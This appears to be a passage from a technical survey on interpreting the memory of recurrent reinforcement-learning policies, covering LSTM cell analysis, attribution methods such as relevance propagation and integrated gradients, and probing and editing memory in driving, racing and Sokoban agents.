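*Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes DRLIVE, a later tool that extends this kind of inspection to agents for several Atari games. DRLIVE sorts both hidden states and cell states by a set of metrics to help users find interpretable cells. Users can also change the agent's input and watch the response, which lets them test a guess instead of only looking for more examples of it. The team validated the tool in studies with several deep-learning experts. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still includes a 2020 tool for an agent's latent memory in its overview of visual toolkits.

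### Ranking cells by their share in the action

Sorting by size has a weakness that two studies at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL) tried to remove. Lee, van Baar and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the contribution and temporal dependency of LSTM layers*, examined an LSTM policy that tilts a circular maze to roll a ball to the centre. The policy learned by reinforcement in a simulator, and the team then fine-tuned it on a real robot arm. At each step, it gives a score to each of five actions (four directions of tilt and doing nothing) and takes the action with the highest score. The score of an action a is a weighted sum over the hidden values, so each cell's part in it is simply its weight times its hidden value. Lee and colleagues set negative parts to zero and computed each cell's share as

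$$\text{share}_j = \frac{\max(0,\, W_{aj}h_j)}{\sum_k \max(0,\, W_{ak}h_k)}$$

Suppose one cell has a hidden value of 0.9 and a weight of 0.1, and another has a hidden value of 0.3 and a weight of 2. The first looks three times as important in a heat map, but it adds 0.09 to the score while the second adds 0.6. *DRLViz* defends using raw size by arguing that modern training methods make high activity in an unused unit very unlikely. Even if that is true, a unit can be useful for something other than the current action, and the size of its value doesn't show which action it supports.

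In a run on the real robot, at each time step, fewer than 10% of the cells supplied half of the winning score. Some cells contributed to only one of the five actions. Lee and colleagues chose four cells and plotted where the ball was when each was among the main contributors. Two contributed only while the ball was in a small region of the maze, and the other two only while it was in a particular ring.

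These four cells look like place detectors, but this is hard to establish in the maze because each region requires particular tilts. A cell that promotes a tilt to the left will be active wherever the ball has to go left. The share is also an imperfect measure of a cell's influence. A cell that adds 0.6 to all five action scores has a large share but doesn't affect which action the policy chooses. A cell that has no weight in the action scores but controls the gates of other cells has a share of zero, even if the policy would fail without it.

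For each cell, Lee and colleagues also measured the delay between the moment its gate value rose above a threshold and the moment its share in the action did. In 40 simulated runs, the delay was ten steps or less while the ball was far from the centre but sometimes exceeded 20 steps close to it. The team attributes the longer delays to the ball accelerating faster near the centre, so that the policy needs more time to slow it down before a turn. A separate experiment supports a special role for memory near the centre. When the team stopped passing the previous states to the LSTM, the policy could still move the ball inward but took longer at the last gate. The delays are weaker evidence, because an output gate that opens early shows when a cell's content became available to the rest of the policy, and the network may have stored that content much earlier.

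The second MERL study, *DynamicsExplorer* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2020), examined a policy with 256 cells for the same maze, largely using principal components instead of single cells. A principal component is a weighted sum of all 256 hidden values, chosen so that the first few components account for most of the variation. The tool displays enough components to cover 90% of the variance and shows how much each contributes to the action scores. It also lets a user mark a pattern in the memory and search all the recorded runs for similar ones.

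He and colleagues tested the policy in 120 runs, combining 12 starting positions with 10 levels of friction. When friction was low, the ball sometimes rolled past the gate it should have entered, mainly when it started from the top right corner. This surprised the engineer who had built the policy, who had expected the starting position to make no difference. Another 300 training steps with the ball always starting in that corner removed the fault, whereas training from random positions took about 10,000 more steps. This was the study's most useful result, and it came from plots of the ball's path rather than from reading the memory.

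Searching the memory revealed less. The team selected the components that differed most between a run that overshot and the same run after the extra training, and searched for similar patterns. The six closest matches were all runs of the old policy that overshot at the same gate. This suggests that the pattern is connected with the fault, but the ball followed nearly the same path in those runs, so one would expect similar memories anyway. Two other components tracked the ball's position and the tilt of the maze near one gate, but He and colleagues could not extend this interpretation to the rest of the maze. The tool also covers only the hidden state, so it would have missed anything a cell stored behind a closed output gate.

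### Testing cells with artificial signals

Hasani and colleagues tested LSTM cells the way an engineer characterises an unknown circuit, by applying a simple signal and recording the output. They took one cell out of a trained network, keeping its input weights and its own recurrent weights. They then fed this single-cell network two signals, a sine wave and a step that is 0 for the first half of the test and 1 for the second.

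From the step they computed the change in output and the settling time, which is the time from the jump in the input until the output is within a 90% window of its final value. From the sine wave they computed the output's amplitude and frequency and how closely it moved with the input. Unlike the visual tools, this procedure measures every cell and does not require guessing what a cell might represent. It describes a cell's behaviour, for example as slow and strong, but does not identify what the cell represents.

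Settling time is the most interesting of these measures for a memory, and the LSTM equations show what determines it. If the gates stay constant after the step, the gap between the cell's content and its final value shrinks by the factor f, the forget gate, at every time step. The content therefore gets 90% of the way after

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln f}$$

steps. This is 114 steps for a forget gate of 0.98 and 4 steps for one of 0.5. In a driving policy, a slow cell would be a candidate for storing the cyclist behind the van, and a fast one could only follow what is currently in view.

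The first test used a 64-cell LSTM that received the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time and classified the digit. Hasani and colleagues sorted the cells by the settling time they had measured for each one in isolation, then ran the whole network on a handwritten 6. The fast cells reacted almost at once and the slow ones somewhat later, so the measurements applied to some extent to the intact network, at least for this digit. Around half of the cells moved in the same direction as their input and half in the opposite direction. The distribution of settling times stayed roughly the same in networks of different sizes, which suggests that it depends more on the delays in the data than on the number of cells.

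The team then used ablation to check whether the cells with strong responses were the important ones, removing cells one by one from four networks of 128 cells and measuring the error each time. In the networks for digits and for carbon dioxide levels, removing a cell with a strong response did more damage than removing one with a weak response. The network for share prices showed the same tendency at the extremes of the ranking, but in the protein network all cells mattered about equally.

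Hasani and colleagues count the protein result as a success too, because the amplitudes in that network rose gradually from cell to cell, which they took to predict equal contributions. But they describe the amplitudes in the digit network the same way, and there the strongest cells mattered much more than the others. The average amplitudes were also similar, at 0.73 for digits and 0.68 for proteins. The response tests can thus help rank cells within some networks, but they don't reliably indicate whether a network has important cells. The settling times also need care, because the protein network is the fastest of the four in the study's text but has the longest average settling time in its table.

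A more basic objection is that isolating a cell can change how its gates behave. In the intact network, each gate receives the hidden values of all the cells, but in isolation it receives only its own cell's. Suppose that the other cells normally contribute 3.9 to the sum inside a cell's forget gate, and that everything else in the sum cancels out. The gate is then σ(3.9), or 0.98, and the cell is slow. In isolation, the sum is 0 and the gate is 0.5. The test would give a settling time of 4 steps for a cell that takes 114 steps in the network.

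This matters more when a network's cells rely heavily on one another. The language models of Levy and colleagues performed almost as well without the hidden state in their gates and candidates, so isolating cells might distort such networks only slightly. It could greatly distort networks with strong controller units, like those that Chien and colleagues found. Hasani and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that simple test signals cannot capture the full range of an LSTM's dynamics.

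All four networks learned from labelled data, and none of them chose actions. Driving policies pose a further problem because their LSTM layer receives many inputs at once. In the policy of Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, the layer receives 256 inputs from trained encoders. Stepping all of them from 0 to 1 at once does not correspond to any traffic scene. An engineer could instead use a natural step, such as a cyclist appearing in an otherwise unchanged recording, and apply it to the whole network with its recurrent connections in place. Each cell's settling time would then include the influence of the other cells, but it would no longer be a property of that cell alone.

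### Writing a rule for each unit

One way to study how a unit relates to the road is to try to predict its value from measured quantities such as speed. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) did this in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* for small networks that keep a car in its lane using images from a front camera. They trained the networks without reward, by supervised learning on about 200,000 pairs of images and control commands. They compared six architectures and examined eight units in each. The six were an LSTM, a GRU, a fully connected network without recurrence, and three networks whose units follow differential equations in continuous time: ODE-RNN, CfC and the neural circuit policy (NCP), which has deliberately sparse wiring.

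The procedure has two stages. The first records the car's state and the value of every unit while the network drives, then fits a decision tree for each unit. The tree predicts the unit's value through a series of yes-or-no questions, which may concern the car's speed v, its heading δ, its distance d from the lane centre, its progress along the lane, its heading error μ relative to the lane, or the curvature κ of the road. Each path through the tree contains at most three questions, so it forms a short rule. The second stage trains a classifier to identify, from the unit's value, the rule that probably applies. An engineer could then translate a unit's value into a statement about the car without access to the true state.

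Some of the resulting rules are simple. One GRU unit's value falls in one range when d is at most −0.06, another when d is between −0.06 and 0.11, and a third when d is above 0.11, so it roughly indicates where the car is in its lane. Two other GRU units follow the heading error, with nearly the same thresholds. The LSTM's rules combine variables more often. One of its units has a separate rule for speeds up to 7.25. Between 7.25 and 7.66, its value depends on the position in the lane, and above 7.66 it depends on the heading. Several other LSTM units also combine speed with lane position.

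In each of the LSTM, GRU and NCP networks, seven of the eight units received rules, and the tree found no useful split for the eighth. In the other three networks, all eight units did. This share is far higher than the visual tools achieved, but a tree can nearly always find a split that slightly improves its prediction, so a unit can receive a rule that explains little about it. Wang, Xiao and colleagues therefore also measured how good the rules are.

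Their main score is the mutual information gap. Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each rule P_k, the score takes the unit that carries the most information about whether the rule applies, and subtracts the information carried by the runner-up:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H[P_k]}\Big(I[z^{i^*};P_k]-\max_{j\neq i^*}\tilde I[z^{j};P_k]\Big)$$

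Here z^j is the value of unit j, i* is the best unit for the rule, K is the number of rules and H is the entropy of the rule, used to put all rules on the same scale. The tilde marks a correction for rules that overlap, such as "fast" and "very fast". The score is high when each rule has its own unit and low when several units carry the same information.

The table gives this score and three others for the driving networks. Rule accuracy is the share of conditions inferred from a unit's value that are true of the car's state. Conflict is how often the rules inferred from different units contradict each other, as when one implies a speed below 7.3 and another a speed above 7.6. Driving performance is the share of the path that the car covers without crashing.

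| Network | Information gap | Rule accuracy | Conflict | Driving performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| GRU | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.92 |
| LSTM | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| CfC | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| NCP | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

The LSTM has the second-highest information gap but also the least accurate rules and the most conflict. About half of the conditions that an engineer would infer from its units are false. These results come from one driving task, with no measure of how they vary between training runs. In two other tasks, balancing a pendulum (four units to interpret) and making a simulated two-legged robot run (ten units), the LSTM had the lowest information gap of all six architectures. For these two tasks, the team trained each network five times with PPO. The NCP had the highest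 gap in all three tasks.

The two PPO tasks bring the method closer to reinforcement learning, and one of them produced a finding relevant to safety. In the running robot's NCP, one unit's tree associates a range of the unit's values with a foot touching down too early. When the unit was in that range, the reward at the next step averaged 5.4, compared with 6.2 otherwise, because the robot had braked itself. The unit's value could therefore serve as a warning. However, the policies in these tasks hardly need a memory. For instance, every observation in the pendulum task includes the pendulum's angle and speed.

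The clarity of a unit's rules is a poor guide to how much the car depends on it. Wang, Xiao and colleagues removed the eight units of the driving NCP one at a time. The car drove as well as before without the unit that had no rule, and also without a unit whose rules mostly concern speed. Removing a second speed unit reduced performance only to 0.97, while removing any of the other five reduced it to between 0.03 and 0.29. One of the two speed units has very clear rules, which only divide speed into four ranges. One of the other five has even simpler rules, split by a single threshold on the heading error, but removing it reduced performance to 0.07. The team did not repeat this test on the driving LSTM.

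Wang, Xiao and colleagues also tested with ten people whether the rules help humans. Each person saw the camera image together with the rules inferred from the units and chose which of two steering angles the network would command next. They were right 65% of the time with rules from the NCP and 60% with rules from the other networks, compared with 50% expected from guessing. But the image also contains clues to the steering, and the study had no group that saw only the image, so we can't tell how much the rules contributed.

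A more serious limitation for studying memory, which Wang, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, is that each rule relates a unit's value only to the state of the car at the same time step. If an LSTM cell stores whether a cyclist went behind the van two seconds ago, none of the six quantities contains that fact, because they describe only the car and the lane. The tree would produce either no rule or a rule about speed, since a careful car slows down in that situation. The method therefore works best for units that follow the present, and a unit without a rule could be useless or could be storing information about the past.

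The tree could also be given quantities that describe the past, such as "seconds since a cyclist was last visible". But the engineer would have to think of the right quantity in advance, and with many candidates and 256 cells, some quantities would match a cell by chance. Testing the rules on held-out episodes would guard against chance matches, but not against the correlations between speed, scene and memory that arise because the car reacts to what it sees.

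### Matching units by rhythm

In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022), Li, Peng and colleagues compared units with the agent's motion over stretches of time instead of moment by moment. They used reinforcement learning to train policies that drive a simulated car or move legged robots. Their method records each unit's activity and quantities such as the turning rate, breaks these signals into frequencies, and pairs each quantity with the unit whose frequencies are most similar. A person can then steer the agent by activating the chosen units while the policy is running, without retraining it. In driving tests, this shared control improved safety and performance in traffic scenes that did not appear in training.

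Steering the chosen units shows that they can influence the motion they were paired with, which the display tools cannot show. The pairing itself is weaker evidence, because picking the most similar unit yields a unit for every quantity, however poor the resemblance. The units were also ordinary neurons in policies without a recurrent memory. Applied to an LSTM, the method would probably favour cells involved in repeated movements, such as weaving or correcting the steering. A cell that flips once when the cyclist disappears, and then holds its value until the car has passed the van, has no rhythm for the method to match.

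## Tracing a decision back to earlier observations

An engineer who wants to know why a car braked may only need to find the earlier observation that led to the braking, such as the last frame in which a cyclist was visible, without naming each memory cell. Attribution methods look for such observations by dividing an action's score among the inputs that led to it. In a recurrent policy, these inputs include every observation since the start of the episode, because each may have affected the memory.

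### Integrated gradients through time

The simplest attribution is a gradient. Backpropagation through time, which is used in training, can also show how much the braking score would change if one pixel had been slightly brighter two seconds earlier. This measures sensitivity rather than contribution. If the image of the cyclist has already opened an input gate almost fully, a slightly clearer image would hardly open it further. The gradient is then close to zero even though the cyclist caused the braking.

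Integrated gradients is a method that reduces this problem by comparing the actual observations with a baseline, such as blank or blurred images. It moves from the baseline to the actual observations in small steps and averages the gradients along the way:

$$A_{j,d} = (x_{j,d}-x'_{j,d})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{j,d}}\,d\alpha$$

Here x is the sequence of observations, x′ is the baseline sequence, S is the score of the action at the final step, and x_{j,d} is the d-th number in the observation at step j. The path includes points where the gate is still half closed, so the attributions include the cyclist's effect on opening it. All the attributions add up to S(x) − S(x′), and the attributions for a single frame add up to that frame's contribution to the decision.

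### Relevance propagation and its product rule

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs no baseline. It treats the score as an amount of relevance and passes it backwards through the network, from each unit to the units that fed it, until all of it reaches the observations, apart from small losses to constant terms. In a weighted sum, each input receives relevance in proportion to its weighted value. Where a cell adds a new write to its old content, the method likewise divides the relevance between the two in proportion to their size.

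A product of a gate and a signal has no such natural proportion, because the result would be zero if either factor were zero. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) compare several rules for this case in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*. For standard LSTMs they favour "signal-take-all", which gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, arguing that gates control the flow of information but are not themselves information. They also derive the rule from a Taylor expansion around the nearest point where the product is zero. Because the gate's sigmoid never reaches zero, the signal must be zero at that point, so the signal receives all the relevance. The derivation is exact if the signal passes through a linear function, but only approximate with the usual tanh. Other researchers have split the relevance equally, or in proportion to the values of the gate and the signal.

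With signal-take-all, and if the candidate depends only on the current observation, the write at step j receives

$$R_j = \frac{i_j\,g_j\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k}{c_t}\;R_{c_t}$$

where R_{c_t} is the relevance that arrives at the cell. The numerator is the write's term in the unrolled cell equation, so the rule pays each past write according to how much of it has survived.

A two-step example with made-up numbers shows how much the result depends on the rule. In frame 1 the cyclist is visible, the input gate is 0.9 and the candidate is 0.8, so the cell stores 0.72. In frame 2 only the van is visible. A forget gate of 0.5 reduces the stored 0.72 to 0.36, and an input gate of 0.4 with a candidate of 0.3 adds 0.12, so the cell now holds 0.48. An output gate of 0.9 turns this into a hidden value of about 0.40. With a weight of 3, the cell contributes 1.2 to the score for braking.

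Under signal-take-all, the output gate receives nothing, and the two writes share the 1.2 in the ratio 0.36 to 0.12. Frame 1 gets 0.9 and frame 2 gets 0.3, so the map would show that the car braked mainly because of the cyclist.

Under the equal split, half of the 1.2 goes to the output gate, which frame 2 controls (assuming that each gate depends only on the current frame). Of the other 0.6, the new write receives 0.15 and the old content 0.45. Half of that 0.45 goes to the forget gate, which frame 2 also controls. This leaves 0.225 for frame 1 and 0.975 for frame 2. The cyclist's share has dropped from 75% to 19%, although the network and its decision are the same.

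Integrated gradients has no product rule, but its baseline similarly affects how credit is divided between a gate and the candidate it multiplies. Suppose the input gate rises from 0.1 to 0.9 along the path from the baseline while the candidate rises from 0 to 0.8. Of the resulting write of 0.72, 0.40 is attributed to the candidate and 0.32 to the gate. If the baseline already held the gate at 0.9, all 0.72 would be attributed to the candidate.

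### The Gran Turismo 7 racing agent

In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) applied attribution through time to a driving agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent races in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic driving game, and makes ten decisions per second. It receives a 64 × 64 pixel camera image and measurements of its own motion and steering. Three convolutional layers compress the image, and a GRU with a hidden state of 512 numbers combines it with the other inputs. During training only, the critic also received the shape of the track and the positions of nearby opponents. Starting last against 19 game-controlled cars, the agent beat a human champion on two tracks and surpassed most of the champion's races on a third, where it spent more time in contact with other cars.

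The team computed the maps using blurred images as the baseline and 20 steps from the baseline to the actual images. Maps of single frames highlighted the lower parts of nearby cars and their shadows, or treelines and the vanishing point on straights. The team then traced the action in the last frame of a short sequence back through the GRU to earlier frames, shown at half-second intervals. Visual features in these earlier frames contributed to the final action, including information that the last frame no longer contained. Lee, Seno and colleagues interpret this as the agent using earlier frames to infer its opponents' positions and movement.

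In the ablations, variants with a smaller memory or none did worse, which suggests that the agent needs memory. The team trained each variant for 5,000 epochs, a quarter of the full training, and tested it in 500 races on the Tokyo track. Reducing the hidden state from 512 numbers to 128 made the agent finish noticeably further back. Without any recurrent memory, the agent overtook nobody, which is plausible because a single image does not show how fast an opponent is moving. But these variants learned from scratch with less memory, so the results do not show which stored frames the full agent uses, or whether the maps identify them correctly.

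The team did not test its attribution maps for past frames. As evidence that highlighted pixels matter, it cites a study of an earlier time-trial agent, *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024), in which disturbing the highlighted image features made the agent drive significantly worse. However, that agent had no recurrent memory, and the highlights came from a different method, so the test does not show whether attribution to past frames is accurate.

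### Testing whether the maps are faithful

An attribution method produces a map even when the map is wrong, so researchers have tested such methods on networks where they know the correct answer. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained LSTMs with a single cell to read a series of numbers and output the sum or the difference of two marked ones. All the relevance should go to these two numbers. In a second test, they removed up to three words per sentence, in order of relevance, from the input to an LSTM that rates film reviews, and measured how far its accuracy fell. In the last column of the table, 0 is the fall from removing random words and 100 is the fall from removing the words chosen by the most direct deletion test.

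| Method | Relevance on the two numbers, addition | Relevance on the two numbers, subtraction | Effect of removing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 99.7% | 98.3% | 66 |
| Occlusion | 99.8% | 25.4% | 96 |
| Relevance propagation, signal-take-all | 99.95% | 99.3% | 97 |
| Relevance propagation, equal split | 54.1% | 42.3% | −3 |
| Relevance propagation, proportional split | 18.1% | 15.0% | 15 |

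Signal-take-all is the only method in the table that did well throughout. Occlusion, which sets one input to zero and records the change in the output, failed at subtraction, probably because the network had not been trained on sequences with one of the two numbers missing. Deleting the frame that shows the cyclist from a driving recording could disrupt a policy's output in the same way.

Signal-take-all may work less well in LSTMs with more cells. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that its results on the arithmetic tasks got worse when they added cells, and they suspect that the gates then also store the numbers. If so, signal-take-all misses part of the memory, because it gives gates no credit. A driving policy with 256 cells is large enough for this to happen.

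The evidence for integrated gradients is mixed. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) found that the method did worse than relevance propagation on recurrent text networks. *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (2019) deleted the text with the highest attribution and measured the average drop in the prediction. Integrated gradients caused a slightly larger drop than plain gradients on an LSTM (0.253 against 0.243), but a smaller one on a GRU, the type of memory in the racing agent (0.255 against 0.272).

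In the test closest to driving, integrated gradients performed better than relevance propagation. *Explainable Online Lane Change Predictions on a Digital Twin* (Wehner, Powlesland and colleagues, 2022) studies an LSTM trained on labelled examples to predict whether a car on a German motorway will change lanes within 2.5 seconds. The LSTM reads four snapshots covering 1.5 seconds. The team hid the inputs with the highest attribution in 2,315 cases, and accuracy fell further when integrated gradients was used to choose those inputs than when relevance propagation was. Wehner and colleagues attribute this result to layer normalisation, which rescales the sums inside the LSTM so that its gates rarely saturate. In a standard LSTM, gradients nearly vanish once the input to σ is beyond ±4 or the input to tanh is beyond ±2.

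However, Wehner and colleagues added up each vehicle's relevance over all four snapshots before ranking the inputs, so this test showed whether a method had found the right vehicle but not the right moment.

Wang, He and colleagues (2025) examined the timing in agents trained by reinforcement learning in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*. They built pairs of simple games. In the fully visible version of each game, the current image contains everything the agent needs, so no earlier image should matter. The team trained agents with seven kinds of memory, including a GRU but no standard LSTM, and measured each past image's share of the total gradient of the estimated reward. In every fully visible game, a substantial part of the gradient fell in the first two thirds of the episode, even though the agents had a connection that bypassed the memory. The team calls this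 value smearing.

The agents did depend on the irrelevant images. Adding noise to a single past image, or shuffling the first few, changed their later estimates and actions. At least in these cases, the gradient maps had revealed a real fault in the agents. Even a faithful map for Gran Turismo would therefore not prove that the earlier frames helped. An opponent's position two seconds ago may influence the steering because the agent needs this information, or because the agent never learned to ignore it.

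### An LSTM rebuilt for attribution

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, which is to change the LSTM until attribution becomes simple. One of their versions has these equations, where a and b are fixed scale factors:

$$
\begin{aligned}
g_t &= a\,\sigma(W_c x_t + b_c) && \text{(candidate value)}\\
i_t &= \sigma(U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
c_t &= c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t && \text{(cell state)}\\
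h_t &= b\,\tanh(c_t) && \text{(hidden state)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Removing the forget gate keeps old writes from fading, so their relevance does not shrink with age. The candidate depends only on the current observation, so its relevance goes to that observation instead of back into the memory. Without an output gate, a later step cannot hide or release what an earlier one wrote. A milder version keeps an output gate that only other cells control, and the simplest version has no gates at all.

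The candidate is also always positive, so the content of a cell never decreases. This prevents the very large shares that arise when positive and negative writes nearly cancel. If a standard cell receives writes of +0.50 and −0.45, it holds 0.05, and dividing a score of 1.2 between the writes proportionally gives shares of +12 and −10.8. When all writes are positive, every share lies between 0 and 1.2.

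The team demonstrated this LSTM in a small reinforcement-learning task. An agent moves left and right along a line, where it can collect a moneybag and coins. Only coins collected after the moneybag count, and the agent receives the whole reward at the end. The LSTM learned to predict the reward from complete episodes but did not choose the agent's actions. The team then used relevance propagation to find the events behind a prediction.

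Signal-take-all gave relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag, which acted only through a gate. The LSTM had stored the moneybag in its memory and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter. The equal and proportional splits, which had failed the arithmetic and film-review tests, gave relevance to both the moneybag and the moves that led to it. The right rule depends on how a network uses its gates, which an engineer usually does not know in advance. If the sight of a cyclist only opened a gate through which the van then triggered the braking, signal-take-all would give relevance only to the van.

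The demonstration comes from a method for speeding up reinforcement learning, which Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, introduced for tasks where rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them. In RUDDER, an LSTM predicts the total reward of an episode at every step, and the algorithm pays out each change in the prediction as an immediate reward:

$$\tilde r_t = \hat G_t - \hat G_{t-1}$$

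If the prediction rises from one coin to five when the agent picks up the moneybag, that step earns a reward of 4. Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered integrated gradients and relevance propagation but chose to use differences between predictions. The other two methods use information from later in the episode, which can make the new rewards vary a lot.

On 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to PPO led to faster learning in 32 and higher final scores in 29, with the clearest gains in games with long delays. Attribution can therefore help training even when it is imperfect, though other methods can be faster. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, compared RUDDER with a statistical test of which parts of the state the agent's actions control. In a task where one decision determines a reward 50 steps later, RUDDER needed 3,327 episodes on average, while the statistical method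 needed 1,532. The statistical method relies on the agent fully observing a small number of state variables, which a car in traffic cannot do.

The rebuilt LSTM is simpler, but its main drawback is that it cannot forget. Suppose each cyclist adds 0.72 to a cell and the scale factor b is 1. The first cyclist raises the hidden value from 0 to 0.62, but after five cyclists the cell holds 3.6, and the sixth raises the hidden value by only 0.001. The cell also cannot record that a cyclist has ridden away. A second cell could count departures, and the layers that read the memory could subtract one from the other, but both cells would saturate in the same way. This may not matter in a short episode with a fixed end, like the moneybag task, but a car that drives for an hour needs to clear its memory.

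Removing the observation from the input gate also has a drawback. The gate can no longer open in response to a cyclist appearing, so the candidate has to detect the cyclist by itself. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues expect that the simplified LSTM could solve the same problems as the standard one, though perhaps only with more cells. They did not test this on driving.

### Where a decision came from and what the memory holds

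Attribution starts from an action, so it misses anything in the memory that does not affect that action. Suppose the car is waiting at a red light and a memory cell holds information about a cyclist, but the cell's output gate is closed. A faithful attribution map will highlight the light and assign no relevance to the frame that showed the cyclist, even though the gate could open and the information could affect the car's driving as soon as the light turns green.

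Even when the cyclist's frame receives credit, the map does not show whether the policy stored the cyclist's position or only a signal to slow down. The two memories would lead to different behaviour if the cyclist reappeared on the left, but the maps for the first braking could look the same.

The trace also stops at the observations and does not show what caused them. If the car stays slow only because it has already braked for the cyclist, a faithful map assigns credit to its current speed and not to the cyclist's frame. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe a related problem in predicting rewards, which they call explaining away, where an earlier action gets no credit because a later state already reflects its effect. RUDDER counters this by giving its LSTM the differences between successive states. An engineer examining a finished driving policy cannot change its inputs this way, and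 would have to run a second attribution on the earlier moment when the car began to slow down.

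## Reading the whole memory with probes, and testing the reading by changing it

When a policy spreads a fact over many cells, an engineer can look for the pattern that the cells form together. The usual tool is a linear probe, a small model that learns to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity while the network itself stays fixed. For a question with K possible answers, the probe computes one score per answer from the memory vector g and turns the scores into probabilities:

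$$l_k = w_k^\top g + b_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_{m=1}^{K} e^{l_m}}$$

Training on recorded episodes adjusts the weights w_k and the constants b_k until the correct answers get high probabilities. The engineer then tests the probe on new episodes. A yes-or-no question needs only one score, which σ turns into a probability. Suppose a probe for "cyclist behind the van" gives cell 3 a weight of 6, cell 9 a weight of 8 and every other cell a weight of 0, with a constant of −4. If the two cells hold 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 2.2 and the probability is 90%. If both hold 0.1, the score is −2.6 and the probability is 7%. The probe has to be this simple because a large network could compute the answer itself from raw information in the memory, so its success would reveal little about how the policy represents cyclists.

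### Comparisons that a probe needs

A probe can score well for reasons unrelated to what the policy has learned. One check is to train the same kind of probe on the raw observation and compare the scores. The current observation doesn't show a hidden cyclist, but it does include the car's speed, which alone gave the right answer in 90 of the 100 van passes in the earlier example. A memory probe that is right in 92 passes therefore provides almost no information beyond the car's speed.

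Another check is to probe an untrained copy of the network. Even with random weights, an LSTM's memory keeps traces of recent observations for a while, so a probe may recover them although the network has learned nothing. Only the amount by which the probe does better on the trained network reflects learning. Both networks should receive the same recorded episodes, because an untrained policy driving on its own would soon leave the road and receive different observations.

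The choice of target also matters. Under partial observability, even a perfect memory cannot contain the true state of the hidden part of the world. The most it can contain is the belief state, which is the probability of each possible hidden state given everything observed so far. Suppose a cyclist has just gone behind the van. In each second, there is a 20% chance that the cyclist turns into a driveway unseen, and otherwise a 30% chance that the cyclist rides out into view. If nobody appears for a second, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the cyclist is still there as

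$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.7}{0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2} \approx 0.74$$

If no cyclist appears for another second, the belief is 0.50. A probe for "is the cyclist there?" would then be right only half the time, even on an ideal memory, but a probe for the belief could be exactly right. A fading cell value may therefore be a correct estimate rather than a leak. In a simulator with known probabilities, an engineer can compute the belief and measure how closely the memory follows it.

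A probe that passes all these checks shows that the information is in the memory. The policy may still not use it, because an output gate may block it or the later layers may give it no weight.

### Writing a false memory

To find out whether the policy uses a pattern, an engineer can write the pattern into the memory and watch what the car does. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, make the smallest change that raises a probe's score to a chosen level α:

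$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h)$$

Here h is the activity that the probe reads and p is the probe's weight vector. With the cyclist probe above and α = 6.2, the edit changes two cells from 0.1 each to 0.39 and 0.48, which raises the probe's reading from 7% to 90%. If the car now slows down for a van with nobody behind it, the edit has changed its driving.

This is stronger evidence than a probe's score, but it can also mislead. Adding the same multiple of p every time made Taufeeque and colleagues' agent act randomly, probably because the edits pushed its memory into states it never reaches on its own. Researchers therefore compare an edit with one of the same size in a random direction. The probe's direction may also overlap with another pattern, such as a general signal to brake. An engineer can check for this by looking for a more specific effect, such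 as the car leaving more room on the side where the cyclist would emerge.

A failed edit is hard to interpret because the network may also store the fact elsewhere or overwrite the edit at the next step.

### Decoding plans in a Sokoban network

Researchers have applied these methods most thoroughly to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network is a ConvLSTM, an LSTM whose memory is a grid with separate cells for each square of the board. It computes each square's gates from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same small set of weights, called a kernel, for every square. The network has three layers, each with 32 cells per square, and it runs all three layers three times before every move. Each run through the three layers is called a tick.

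Because the whole board is visible at every step, the agent can use its memory to carry an unfinished calculation from one move to the next, rather than to store hidden facts. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained such a network by reinforcement learning for two billion steps. When they made the agent wait for six steps at the start, it solved an extra 4.7% of levels. The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching any box. In most levels, replacing the circle with waiting left its route unchanged for at least the next 30 steps, which suggests that the agent circled to gain time for calculation.

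Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself in a separately trained network of the same design. For every square, one probe predicted which direction the agent would next push a box off it, or "never". Another predicted which direction the agent would next step onto it from. The smallest probes read only the 32 cell values at one square of one layer and had 160 weights. The team trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

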